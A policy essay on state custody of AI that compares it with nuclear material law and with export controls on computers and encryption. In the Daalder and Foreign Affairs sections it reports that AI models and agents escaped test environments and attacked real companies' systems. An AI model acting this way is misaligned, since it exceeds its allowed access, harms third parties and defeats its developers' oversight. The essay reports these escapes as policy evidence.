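# Placing artificial intelligence under state custody: which AI development would be covered, and on what threat

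## What a state would take custody of, and what counts as artificial intelligence

Under proposals for state custody of artificial intelligence, a government would hold or control the most dangerous AI systems itself, and companies, universities and private persons could have them only on its terms. Supporters usually compare AI with nuclear material. Nobody may keep plutonium at home, however good their intentions, and they argue that an AI system that could help a stranger design a pathogen or break into a power grid should be restricted in the same way.

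A government that wanted to take custody of AI would have to decide what to take. Plutonium is a metal that officials can weigh and find with a radiation detector. With AI, the target could be a hall full of chips, a computer file, a company, or the knowledge of a few thousand researchers, and a law aimed at one of these will often miss the others. Officials would also need a definition of AI, and the definitions now in force are broad enough to include spam filters.

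### Forms of control

Custody is easy to confuse with its neighbours, so take one company with one finished AI model and see what changes for it.

A state that owns a model has title to it and can sell, lend or destroy it. An owner can leave its property with someone else, as the American government did with reactor fuel in the 1950s, so title does not determine where the model is kept. Custody means that the state holds the model and controls access to it, and even the company's own staff work on the state's terms. The company may still own the model on paper, and may even keep earning money from it.

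Licensing leaves the model on the company's servers, but the state bans an activity for everybody and then permits some to do it. American exports of AI chips to China work this way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Registration is lighter, because the company tells the state that the model exists and carries on. A reporting duty continues after registration and might cover test results, a security breach or a plan to train a larger model.

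One way to tell these apart is by what happens if the responsible official does nothing for a year. A company that needs a licence has to wait, while one that only has to register or report can go ahead. Licensing can also amount to custody in practice, when a permit's conditions fix the building, the guards and who has access.

American policy in late 2026 stops well short of state custody. Donald Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarizes them as internal controls on models, an internal team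 to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

### How a model comes to exist

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. Training sets the weights, which in a language model start out random. The developer's computers run a stretch of text through the procedure, compare the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words.

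Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. For models that use all of their weights on every word, a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

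Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes about two FLOP per weight for each token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run used as much computation as thirty billion such answers. At two bytes each, its 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Developers rarely release a model straight from its first training. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) describe the later stage, post-training, as adapting a base model to human preferences, safety constraints and particular tasks. This stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning needs far less computation than the original training, and anyone with the model's weights can do it, including someone who wants to remove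 the safety constraints.

### Six things a state could control

Chips are the most like a controlled metal, because they are physical objects that a factory can count and a customs officer can inspect. But a chip that trains a language model can also simulate weather, and it can be used remotely. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address one form of remote use, in which Chinese developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad. Chip control fits well with a general principle in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) that interventions are blunter further upstream in the industry, which the paper traces from chip makers through cloud companies and model developers to end users.

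A training run uses a great many chips and a lot of power, so while it lasts an inspector can observe it and a regulator can stop it. Once it ends, only the weights remain for a state to take into custody.

The weights come closest to what people have in mind when they talk about locking AI up, since whoever has them can run the model. But they can be copied perfectly, so a state that holds 99 of 100 copies has prevented very little, and nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Capabilities can also leak more slowly through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ravindran and colleagues report that this can pass new patterns of reasoning from the large model to the small one, so someone who never has access to the weights may still obtain part of what made them worth protecting.

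Research knowledge is even harder to collect. It includes published papers, private code, and the judgement of engineers who know which ideas failed. A state can classify documents and bind people to secrecy, but it can't make a paper secret again after thousands of people have read it.

A government could instead take control of the company by buying it, seizing it or putting its own people on the board. This would cover the weights, the staff and the unwritten knowledge together. It would also cover the billing system and the customer-service chatbot, but not the company's competitors.

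Finally, a state could leave the model where it is and forbid certain uses of it. Much existing American law on AI takes this form. For example, Curl and Rozenshtein count nearly all the states as having banned nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Rules on use leave ordinary software alone, but they depend on catching the user, usually after the act, which makes them a poor safeguard against the release of a pathogen.

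### The four parts of a coverage rule

Besides an object, a rule needs a test that determines which examples of the object are covered, a threat that justifies the control, and a duty for whoever has a covered example. A simple export rule might require a licence (the duty) for chips (the object) above a stated performance (the test), because a foreign army could use them (the threat).

The parts of a rule can each be clear and still not fit together, so that the rule misses its target. For example, a state that fears biological weapons might require a licence for every very large training run. A chatbot with no useful knowledge of biology would then need a licence because it is large, while a model that designs DNA, trained on genomes with a fraction of the computation, would not.

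Curl and Rozenshtein reach a similar view from a survey of bills. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and journalists called all of it "AI legislation", whether the subject was election deepfakes, biased hiring tools or rogue systems. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms into misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic damage, security threats and psychological harm, and argue that rules work better the more precisely their writers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They admit that the categories overlap, as when an algorithm that charges each customer a different price raises questions of privacy, economics and bias.

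Of the six, security threats make by far the most natural case for custody. An audit or a lawsuit is the right response to an unfair hiring tool, and the state would gain little by taking custody of it. Custody makes sense where a single escape could do damage that no court can undo. Few systems fit that description, so the test for custody has to be narrow.

### What the statutes define as AI

The statutory definitions are broad. The American one is in title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401(3). Counsel Stack, an online edition of the code, traces it to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The section defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions" influencing real or virtual environments. Under this definition,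 such systems use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Most of this definition excludes very little, because "varying levels" of autonomy includes low levels and a system that "may" adapt does not have to. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends mainly on whether it "infers". Under Recital 12, the definition should leave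 out systems that only execute rules written by people, and the European Commission added non-binding guidelines on the point in February 2025.

Here is how five familiar kinds of software come out.

| System | Section 9401(3), United States | Article 3(1), European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learned from labelled mail | Yes: it predicts which mail is junk and moves it | Yes: the Commission's guidelines use spam detection as an example |
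| Chess engine | Yes if it learned to judge positions; arguable if programmers wrote the judgement by hand | Yes if it learned; no if it only searches moves with hand-written scoring |
| Bank's credit-scoring model | Yes: it predicts default and influences a loan | Yes if machine-learned; doubtful for a simple regression |
| DNA-design model | Yes: it predicts or recommends sequences | Yes, though the Act exempts some research systems |
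| Large general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |

Two chess engines may play equally well and look the same on the screen, even if one searches millions of moves and scores each position with a formula written by a programmer, while the other scores positions with a small neural network. In Europe, only the second counts as an AI system, though a state concerned about danger would have no reason to treat them differently.

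It can be hard to say whether a credit-scoring system counts as AI. Banks were using statistical scorecards to assess borrowers long before anyone called it AI, and the Commission's guidelines exclude some simple, established methods from the definition without drawing a very clear line. The Act classes AI systems used to assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, because a wrong score can prevent someone from getting a loan. That risk is a good reason to supervise these systems, but not to place them under state custody.

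Of the four specialised systems in the table, the DNA-design model is the main concern, because it meets both definitions and is the only one with an obvious link to mass harm. But Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A bank's scoring model can therefore carry heavier duties in Europe than a laboratory's model for writing genomes. The drafters were not being careless, since they were mainly thinking of people affected by automated decisions.

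"All AI" would cover most software that acts on patterns it has learned from data, and much of that software is ordinary. Curl and Rozenshtein mention search engines, pricing algorithms and robots among the things now called AI. The breadth did little harm in the American statute, which Congress wrote to coordinate federal research, because a loose definition there could at worst send a grant to the wrong project. The European Act also starts with a broad definition, but it applies its heavier duties to particular uses and models. If a state took custody of everything that either definition covers, it would take over even spam filters.

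### The narrower word, "frontier"

Most people who want strong controls on AI do not mean them to cover spam filters, and they say "frontier AI" to make that clear. But users of the term disagree about what it means. Ravindran and colleagues find no single agreed definition and compare several.

One common definition of frontier models is relative, covering highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 used similar wording. The boundary moves as the most advanced models improve, which saves legislators some work, but a model can leave the category without changing if competitors overtake it.

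Another definition includes the danger itself, covering "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. (Developers train a foundation model broadly and then adapt it to many tasks.) This is closer to what a custody law would need, but someone has to decide which capabilities count and how to test for them, and the word "could" gives that person a lot of discretion.

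Governments have often used training compute as the threshold, imposing duties above a set number of FLOP, because a developer can calculate the figure before the run begins. Ravindran and colleagues also report a more cautious position, that a fixed number makes sense only if a model's risk depends on its absolute scale and not on its place relative to the frontier. A model that is dangerous because of what it can do stays dangerous after better ones appear, so a threshold that moves with the frontier would stop covering it too soon. But if the danger comes from being ahead of everybody's defences, it fades as the defences catch up, and a fixed number would keep covering old models unnecessarily.

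Some critics reject the term as hype, arguing that it draws attention away from the harms AI does now and towards hypothetical ones such as human extinction. A better measure of the frontier would not satisfy them, because they object mainly to the threat being emphasized and hardly at all to how the frontier is measured.

These versions nearly reverse the result for the five systems. All of them exclude the spam filter, the chess engine and the scoring model, and cover the large general-purpose model if it is advanced enough. The relative version excludes the DNA-design model because it is not general-purpose, and the model may also fall below a compute threshold. Only the version that makes danger part of the definition has a fair chance of covering it.

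### An order for a new definition

In autumn 2026 the American government set out to replace its definition of artificial intelligence, though not for the purpose of state custody. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text. The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

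For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" did, because section 3 of the order adopts the definition in 9401(3). The order's term therefore includes a spam filter that learned from labelled mail. By contrast, The Standard reports that a pending bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence uses the word only for AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power.

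The same section gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. The adviser had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing one, propose matching changes to other statutes, and recommend any further executive action. The definition must also reflect the capabilities described in section 1 of the order, which include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. This will be difficult because a regulator can't measure either capability, and both descriptions might also fit a good word processor.

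The 60 days ran out on 28 November. No text of the proposal appears to have become public by the end of that month, though Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not require publication. It is unclear whether the adviser delivered the proposal. On the day of the deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) nor IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, which both cover the quarrel that followed, mentions a finished definition.

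Arnold & Porter stress that the order puts no obligations on private companies and changes no statute. Only Congress can change the definition in 9401(3), and doing so could widen or narrow every law that borrows it, including laws that have nothing to do with dangerous systems. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, so the draft would also face a changed legislature.

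## Nuclear material and nuclear secrets from 1946: the first technology owned by the state

Nuclear material was easier to define in 1946 than AI development is now, because Congress could name the substances it wanted the state to hold. These were enriched uranium and plutonium, which had been used in the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year earlier. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members and made it the owner of all such material in the country.

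### What the state took

The Act defined "fissionable material" as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else that the Commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. (Isotopes are versions of an element that differ slightly in weight, and uranium-235 is the rare uranium isotope that can keep a chain reaction going.) Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material, including any produced in the future. Anyone who already owned some would receive compensation. The Commission could let a laboratory keep and look after its sample, which now belonged to the government.

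State ownership also covered the plants that produced fissionable material, except those that were useful for research and too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress used nearly the same test for distributing the material. The Commission had to supply independent researchers as widely as it could, but never with enough for any one of them to build a bomb. In AI law this would be a capability threshold, because coverage depends on what a plant or a quantity of material can be used to do. The test was fairly easy to apply in 1946, since a physicist could work out from a mass or a production rate whether there would be enough for a bomb.

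The Act regulated other materials less strictly than plutonium. Private parties could own ordinary uranium and thorium, which the Act called "source material", but they needed a licence from the Commission to sell or export it once it had been mined. The Commission could exempt quantities it thought unimportant. Laboratories and hospitals could obtain radioactive by-products if they met safety conditions.

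The law allowed commercial use under licence. Before the Commission could issue a licence, it had to report to the president on the social, political, economic and international effects of the proposed use, and Congress then had ninety days of session to consider the report. Apart from some research, a licence could not cover an activity that produced fissionable material along the way. Since a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, this ruled out private nuclear power stations.

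### Restricted data

Congress also took control of information. Section 10 defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission had decided could be published without harming the common defence and security.

All information that falls within the definition of restricted data is secret until somebody releases it, and the definition does not mention who produced it. In ordinary classification, information becomes secret only when an official judges that its release would do damage. The executive order that now governs ordinary classification also limits it to information that the government owns, produces or controls. On a literal reading of the restricted data definition, a physicist who worked out a better bomb design at home would be creating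 a state secret as she wrote. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase is not in the Act.

Someone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, and otherwise up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. With only "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the country or to help a foreign one, the maximum was ten years and a $10,000 fine. As restraints, the Act required the Attorney General to direct every prosecution personally and told the Commission to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas. It is not obvious how the Commission could do this when all new data in the field was secret by default, and Congress soon stopped trying to combine the two for power reactors.

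### Private licences, then private ownership

In 1954, the U.S. Congress rewrote the law to let companies build, own and run reactors under licence. The new Act included sections on licence terms, revocation, hearings and judicial review. It also replaced the term "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material". The government still owned this material and leased it to the utilities as fuel. National Academies Press' *The McMahon Act*, named after the 1946 law, identifies the 1954 Act, with several major amendments, as the basis of today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules.

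Government ownership of reactor fuel lasted another ten years. The 1954 Act included a finding that the common defence required the United States to hold title to all special nuclear material. GovInfo's edition of the code records that Public Law 88–489, of 26 August 1964, repealed that finding. The same law allowed private companies to own the material and, after a transition that ended in 1973, required utilities to own the fuel for their power reactors.

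A utility that owned its fuel still needed a licence to possess it, and the licence set the conditions for storage, guarding and record-keeping. Most of what people want from state custody therefore survived the end of state ownership. In Europe, the Euratom Treaty of 1957 makes special fissile material the property of the European Atomic Energy Community, but gives whoever lawfully holds it an unlimited right to use and consume it. The Community's ownership therefore means very little in practice, and control comes from inspections.

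Nuclear weapons never passed into private ownership, but even for them, custody was separate from the authority to use them. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that from Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military had custody of nearly every American weapon but could not use one without the president's authority.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The hardest case for the rule on restricted data came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had worked this out by reading encyclopaedias and published literature, touring weapons plants and asking people questions, without ever having access to classified papers. The Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons programme, said the article contained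 restricted data, and the government sued to stop publication.

In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979 against publishing Morland's article. American courts almost never forbid publication in advance, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because those papers were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government ask for an injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a state with large resources could build the weapon, but he thought the article might help such a state build it sooner. He believed that wrongly forbidding publication would only delay the magazine, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

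The secret came out before the lawsuit ended. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report with much of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, after officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out his own account of the design in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

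The government withdrew before the appeals court could rule, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to private work. The later encryption cases raised a related question about computer code. Warren's ruling does show that a judge may accept the rule if the feared harm is large enough. In practice the rule failed, because the facts of physics are the same for everyone and several people worked them out independently.

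A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Readers of *The Progressive* had neither, so the controls on material still worked after the information was out. A comparable leak about AI would be harmless only if using what leaked also required something hard to get. A published training method might meet that condition, because using it takes a large number of chips. Little would stop people from using leaked weights, because the expensive part, the training, is already done.

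### How the material categories work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts special nuclear material into three categories according to how useful it would be to a bomb-maker. The categories, set out in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, depend on both the quality and the amount of the material. For uranium, the amount is the weight of the uranium-235 alone.

| Material | Category I (strictest) | Category II | Category III |
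|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, under 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, under 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above its natural level, but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

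Someone could try to stay under the limits by holding a bit of everything, so the rules add the materials together. For Category I the sum is

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233),

where only uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts towards the first term, and uranium-233 is another isotope that works in weapons. Category I starts at 5,000. A site with 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form reaches exactly 5,000 and needs the strictest protection, although either amount alone would be in Category II.

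A fresh fuel assembly for a common type of power reactor holds roughly 460 kg of uranium at about 4 per cent enrichment, or some 18 kg of uranium-235. That is more than three times the Category I amount for highly enriched uranium, but the quality test puts the assembly in Category III because a thief would need an industrial plant to enrich the fuel enough for a bomb.

The 20 per cent enrichment line is partly a convention, since uranium just below it is almost as useful to a bomb-maker as uranium just above it. But the amount of metal needed for a bomb rises as enrichment falls, and physics fixes that relationship, so nobody can get round it with a clever idea. At weapons grade, about 50 kg of bare uranium metal will sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a surrounding reflector reduces the amount needed. At 20 per cent it takes several hundred kilograms, and below about 5 per cent no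 amount is enough. International inspectors set their own thresholds on the same physical basis, and treat 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a first bomb.

The material is also hard to obtain. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which behaves chemically like the rest, so a plant has to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature and has to be made in a reactor. Instruments can detect the radiation from both, although highly enriched uranium is harder to find because a modest layer of lead blocks most of what it emits.

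And it can be counted. A plant measures what it has at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is on the shelves:

inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If a plant's measured stock of nuclear material is well below the amount in its records, some material is missing or somebody has measured badly, and it is often hard to tell which. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't explain the loss of more than 90 kg of highly enriched uranium from a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and historians still argue about where it went. Still, the Commission knew it had a problem and roughly how big it was.

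### Daalder's case for state ownership

People have compared AI with nuclear technology for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others, including those with electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Most people who make the comparison want inspections or a treaty. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, used it in August 2026 to argue for state ownership, amid other calls that year for nationalisation.

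In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder starts with a comparison made by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had written that the most powerful AI systems may be starting to look less like cars and aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Daalder then cites Anthropic's recent disclosure that its models had got out of a test environment three times and attacked the systems of real companies. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed a similar escape by one of its agents, and both companies had found out about the escapes afterwards.

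Daalder argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers think, it belongs with nuclear weapons and drugs, whose possible harms are too large and too permanent to leave to competition. The public does not let companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and it makes drug companies run years of trials. He doesn't expect AI companies to hold back by themselves, since each fears that a less careful rival would take the lead, and governments fear the same about China. He suggests that Anthropic could sell itself and its intellectual property to the European Union instead of selling shares to the public, but he calls the idea outlandish and admits that he has no tidy prescription.

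The consistency argument is strong against anyone who believes Amodei's comparison and still wants no regulation. It is weaker as an argument for ownership, because Daalder's title is about weapons and Amodei's comparison is about material. For over sixty years, American law has barred companies from owning bombs but let them own enriched uranium if they have a licence, guard the uranium and account for it. The precedent supports state ownership if an advanced model is like a finished weapon, but something close to the licensing of a fuel plant if the model is like the material.

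The proposed sale also conflicts with Daalder's own account of the race. He thinks restraint by one party only gives the advantage to someone less careful. Selling a single company would be that kind of restraint, because OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would all carry on.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*Foreign Affairs* published an article on the limits of the nuclear comparison in September 2026. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carried it in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* is a Romanian summary. According to the article, advanced AI is powerful, hard to control and useful for both good and harm, but the nuclear system is a doubtful template for governing it, partly because the technologies differ and partly because the system has worked less well than its admirers think.

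The first difference is that nuclear material is much easier to trace than the components of AI. Digi24 adds that models can be copied, transferred and adapted. The inventory equation can reveal the theft of plutonium because some of the material is missing, but copying a set of weights leaves the original file in place and the inventory difference at zero. The owner has to catch the copying as it happens or find it later in the logs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that little could stop a model's spread once its developer has released it openly.

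Custody can still be useful for a model that nobody has released, because its weights may sit in a handful of data centres, which a state can guard. A state can also count chips, and *Foreign Affairs* discusses a proposal from Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind to allow powerful chips only in countries with adequate regulation of their own. But custody of weights has to succeed every time, whereas losing a few grams of plutonium does not give anyone enough for a bomb.

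Civilian uses are another problem for the comparison with AI. Nuclear technology has a fairly short list of them, and the level of enrichment separates the largest, electricity, from weapons. AI is spreading into almost every industry. The 1946 Act gave hospitals isotopes while withholding plutonium, so AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) seems to go too far in treating AI's generality as a difference so basic that the nuclear comparison can't guide policy. But AI has no equivalent of enrichment levels. The same weights that help a programmer find a flaw in her own code can help somebody else find it in a hospital's, and no version of them can be limited to the first use.

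Gibbons quotes a related point from the English text of the *Foreign Affairs* article, that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a widely usable and improvable capability. Much of the harm from AI would come from people using a model that a company had already put on sale. A government that took over the weights and kept selling access to them would still face that danger, so it would have to decide who could buy it.

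Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who builds them. Governments made the first nuclear weapons, and in 1946 the Commission mostly took over property that the government already had, including everything the wartime bomb project owned, so there were hardly any private owners to compensate. AI comes largely from private companies with strong commercial motives, and according to *Foreign Affairs*, these companies move faster than governments can regulate them. A state that wanted to own one of these companies would need an enormous budget. Daalder mentions estimates that Anthropic's share sale alone could raise a trillion dollars or more.

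Private ownership is less of an obstacle to state control than to state purchase, though. The 1946 Act let the Commission hire contractors to run its plants, subject to frequent inspection and security rules, so the state could use a company's staff without leaving the company in charge. Deciding who would be in charge is harder. Gibbons worries that the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release systems that might eventually harm millions. She compares them to the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, an arrangement that makes most Americans uncomfortable. State ownership would take the decision away from Amodei or Sam Altman of OpenAI, but it might give it to another single person.

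Finally, AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on anything like the scale of Hiroshima. *Foreign Affairs* mentions the escapes from test environments reported by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but says they are unlikely to create lasting political pressure because they did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. Daalder treats the same kind of incident as a theoretical risk becoming real. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of what their systems are doing. But a case for state ownership needs to show that those systems could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon, and the incidents are much weaker evidence of that.

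Congress did not have to argue about the threat in 1946, because nobody doubted what the bomb could do. It admitted in the first section of the Act that it couldn't yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and it expected to revise the law. A legislature acting on AI now would be guessing about the harm as well as the benefits. The *Foreign Affairs* article still argues against waiting for a disaster, and it is hard to disagree, since proof of the worst outcomes would come too late to be useful.

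Its other complaint is that treaties and inspectors get too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early programmes under American pressure, Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian ones, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough and got it. The article also attributes some of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck, citing mainly the Cuban missile crisis.

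Most of this concerns relations between states, whereas a custody law applies within one state. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. The 1946 Act controlled nuclear technology at home reasonably well, in that no private American ever built a bomb. It did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, which ended when the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

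## Computers and encryption as controlled goods, and what the courts said

After nuclear material, the American government tried to control two technologies that have more in common with AI: fast computers and encryption software. It left both in private hands but required a licence to export them. Officials used numerical limits to decide which products were covered, based on calculating speed for computers and key length for encryption. By 2002 they had raised the speed limit almost a thousandfold and had already dropped the key-length limit for most customers.

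### Computers by speed

A foreign military could use a fast computer to design nuclear weapons or break codes, so American companies needed permission to sell one to countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For each processor, an engineer worked out the most operations it could do in a second and adjusted the figure for the length of the numbers it handled. A processor that worked with 64-bit numbers kept its full rate, while one limited to 32-bit numbers kept two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the rating of the whole computer was

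rating = first processor + 0.75 × (sum of the other processors).

The discount allowed for processors slowing each other down, so a computer with four processors of 2,000 MTOPS each was rated at 6,500 MTOPS. An exporter could calculate this rating from a data sheet, without testing the machine. But the rating did not account for how fast the memory could supply the processors with data, which often limits the speed of real programs.

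Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents seven times revised the level above which a sale needed a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors. Where a row below has two numbers, the lower applied to military buyers and the higher to civilian ones.

| Announced | Licence level for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) | How ordinary machines compared |
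|---|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 | Good desktop computers passed it by about 1996 |
| September 1993 | 1,500 | Workstations with several processors reached it by 1996 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 / 7,000 | An Apple home computer passed 2,000 in 1999 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 | Eight-processor business servers passed 6,500 in 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 / 20,000 | Larger business servers passed 12,500 the same year |
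| August 2000 | 28,000 | Servers with 32 processors passed it by 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could link uncontrolled machines to get similar totals |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One of ten named manufacturers made such a server by May 2002 |

The early increases greatly reduced the licensing office's work. Applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* of September 1998. Computer companies took over some customer checks.

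Officials made these increases far more in response to the market than to any new assessment of the danger. When the administration rewrote the rules in January 1996, it judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. Five years later, although those uses remained, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) let companies ship machines of up to 85,000 MTOPS to the same countries without individual licences. Officials mostly looked at what was on sale because no particular speed makes a computer dangerous in the way that a certain mass of plutonium makes a bomb possible.

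In a 1998 defence law, Congress required the president to justify each increase in the export-control threshold by addressing the foreign supply of such computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The justification for 190,000 MTOPS addressed only foreign supply, and GAO found that it was wrong about that. It predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, but when GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the justification, only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

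Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster, because the controls rated each machine separately. GAO told Congress in March 2001 that clustering had made the controls ineffective at keeping military computing power from countries of concern, and called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. The State Department later took a similar view of clusters, but an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. Both views may have been right, because some calculations divide easily among separate computers while others need the processors to exchange results constantly.

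Other exporting countries also adopted 190,000 MTOPS for hardware, according to a later Federal Register notice. They kept a limit of 28,000 on computer technology and software, so a company could export a computer without a licence but still need one to share instructions for building it. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a weighted count of floating-point operations per second. It set the new limit at 0.75 trillion and had raised it to 29 trillion by 2018.

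### Encryption by key length

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed its export as a weapon, under the same Munitions List as tanks and missiles. The threat was to American spying. In a statement that appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official warned that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications from the United States.

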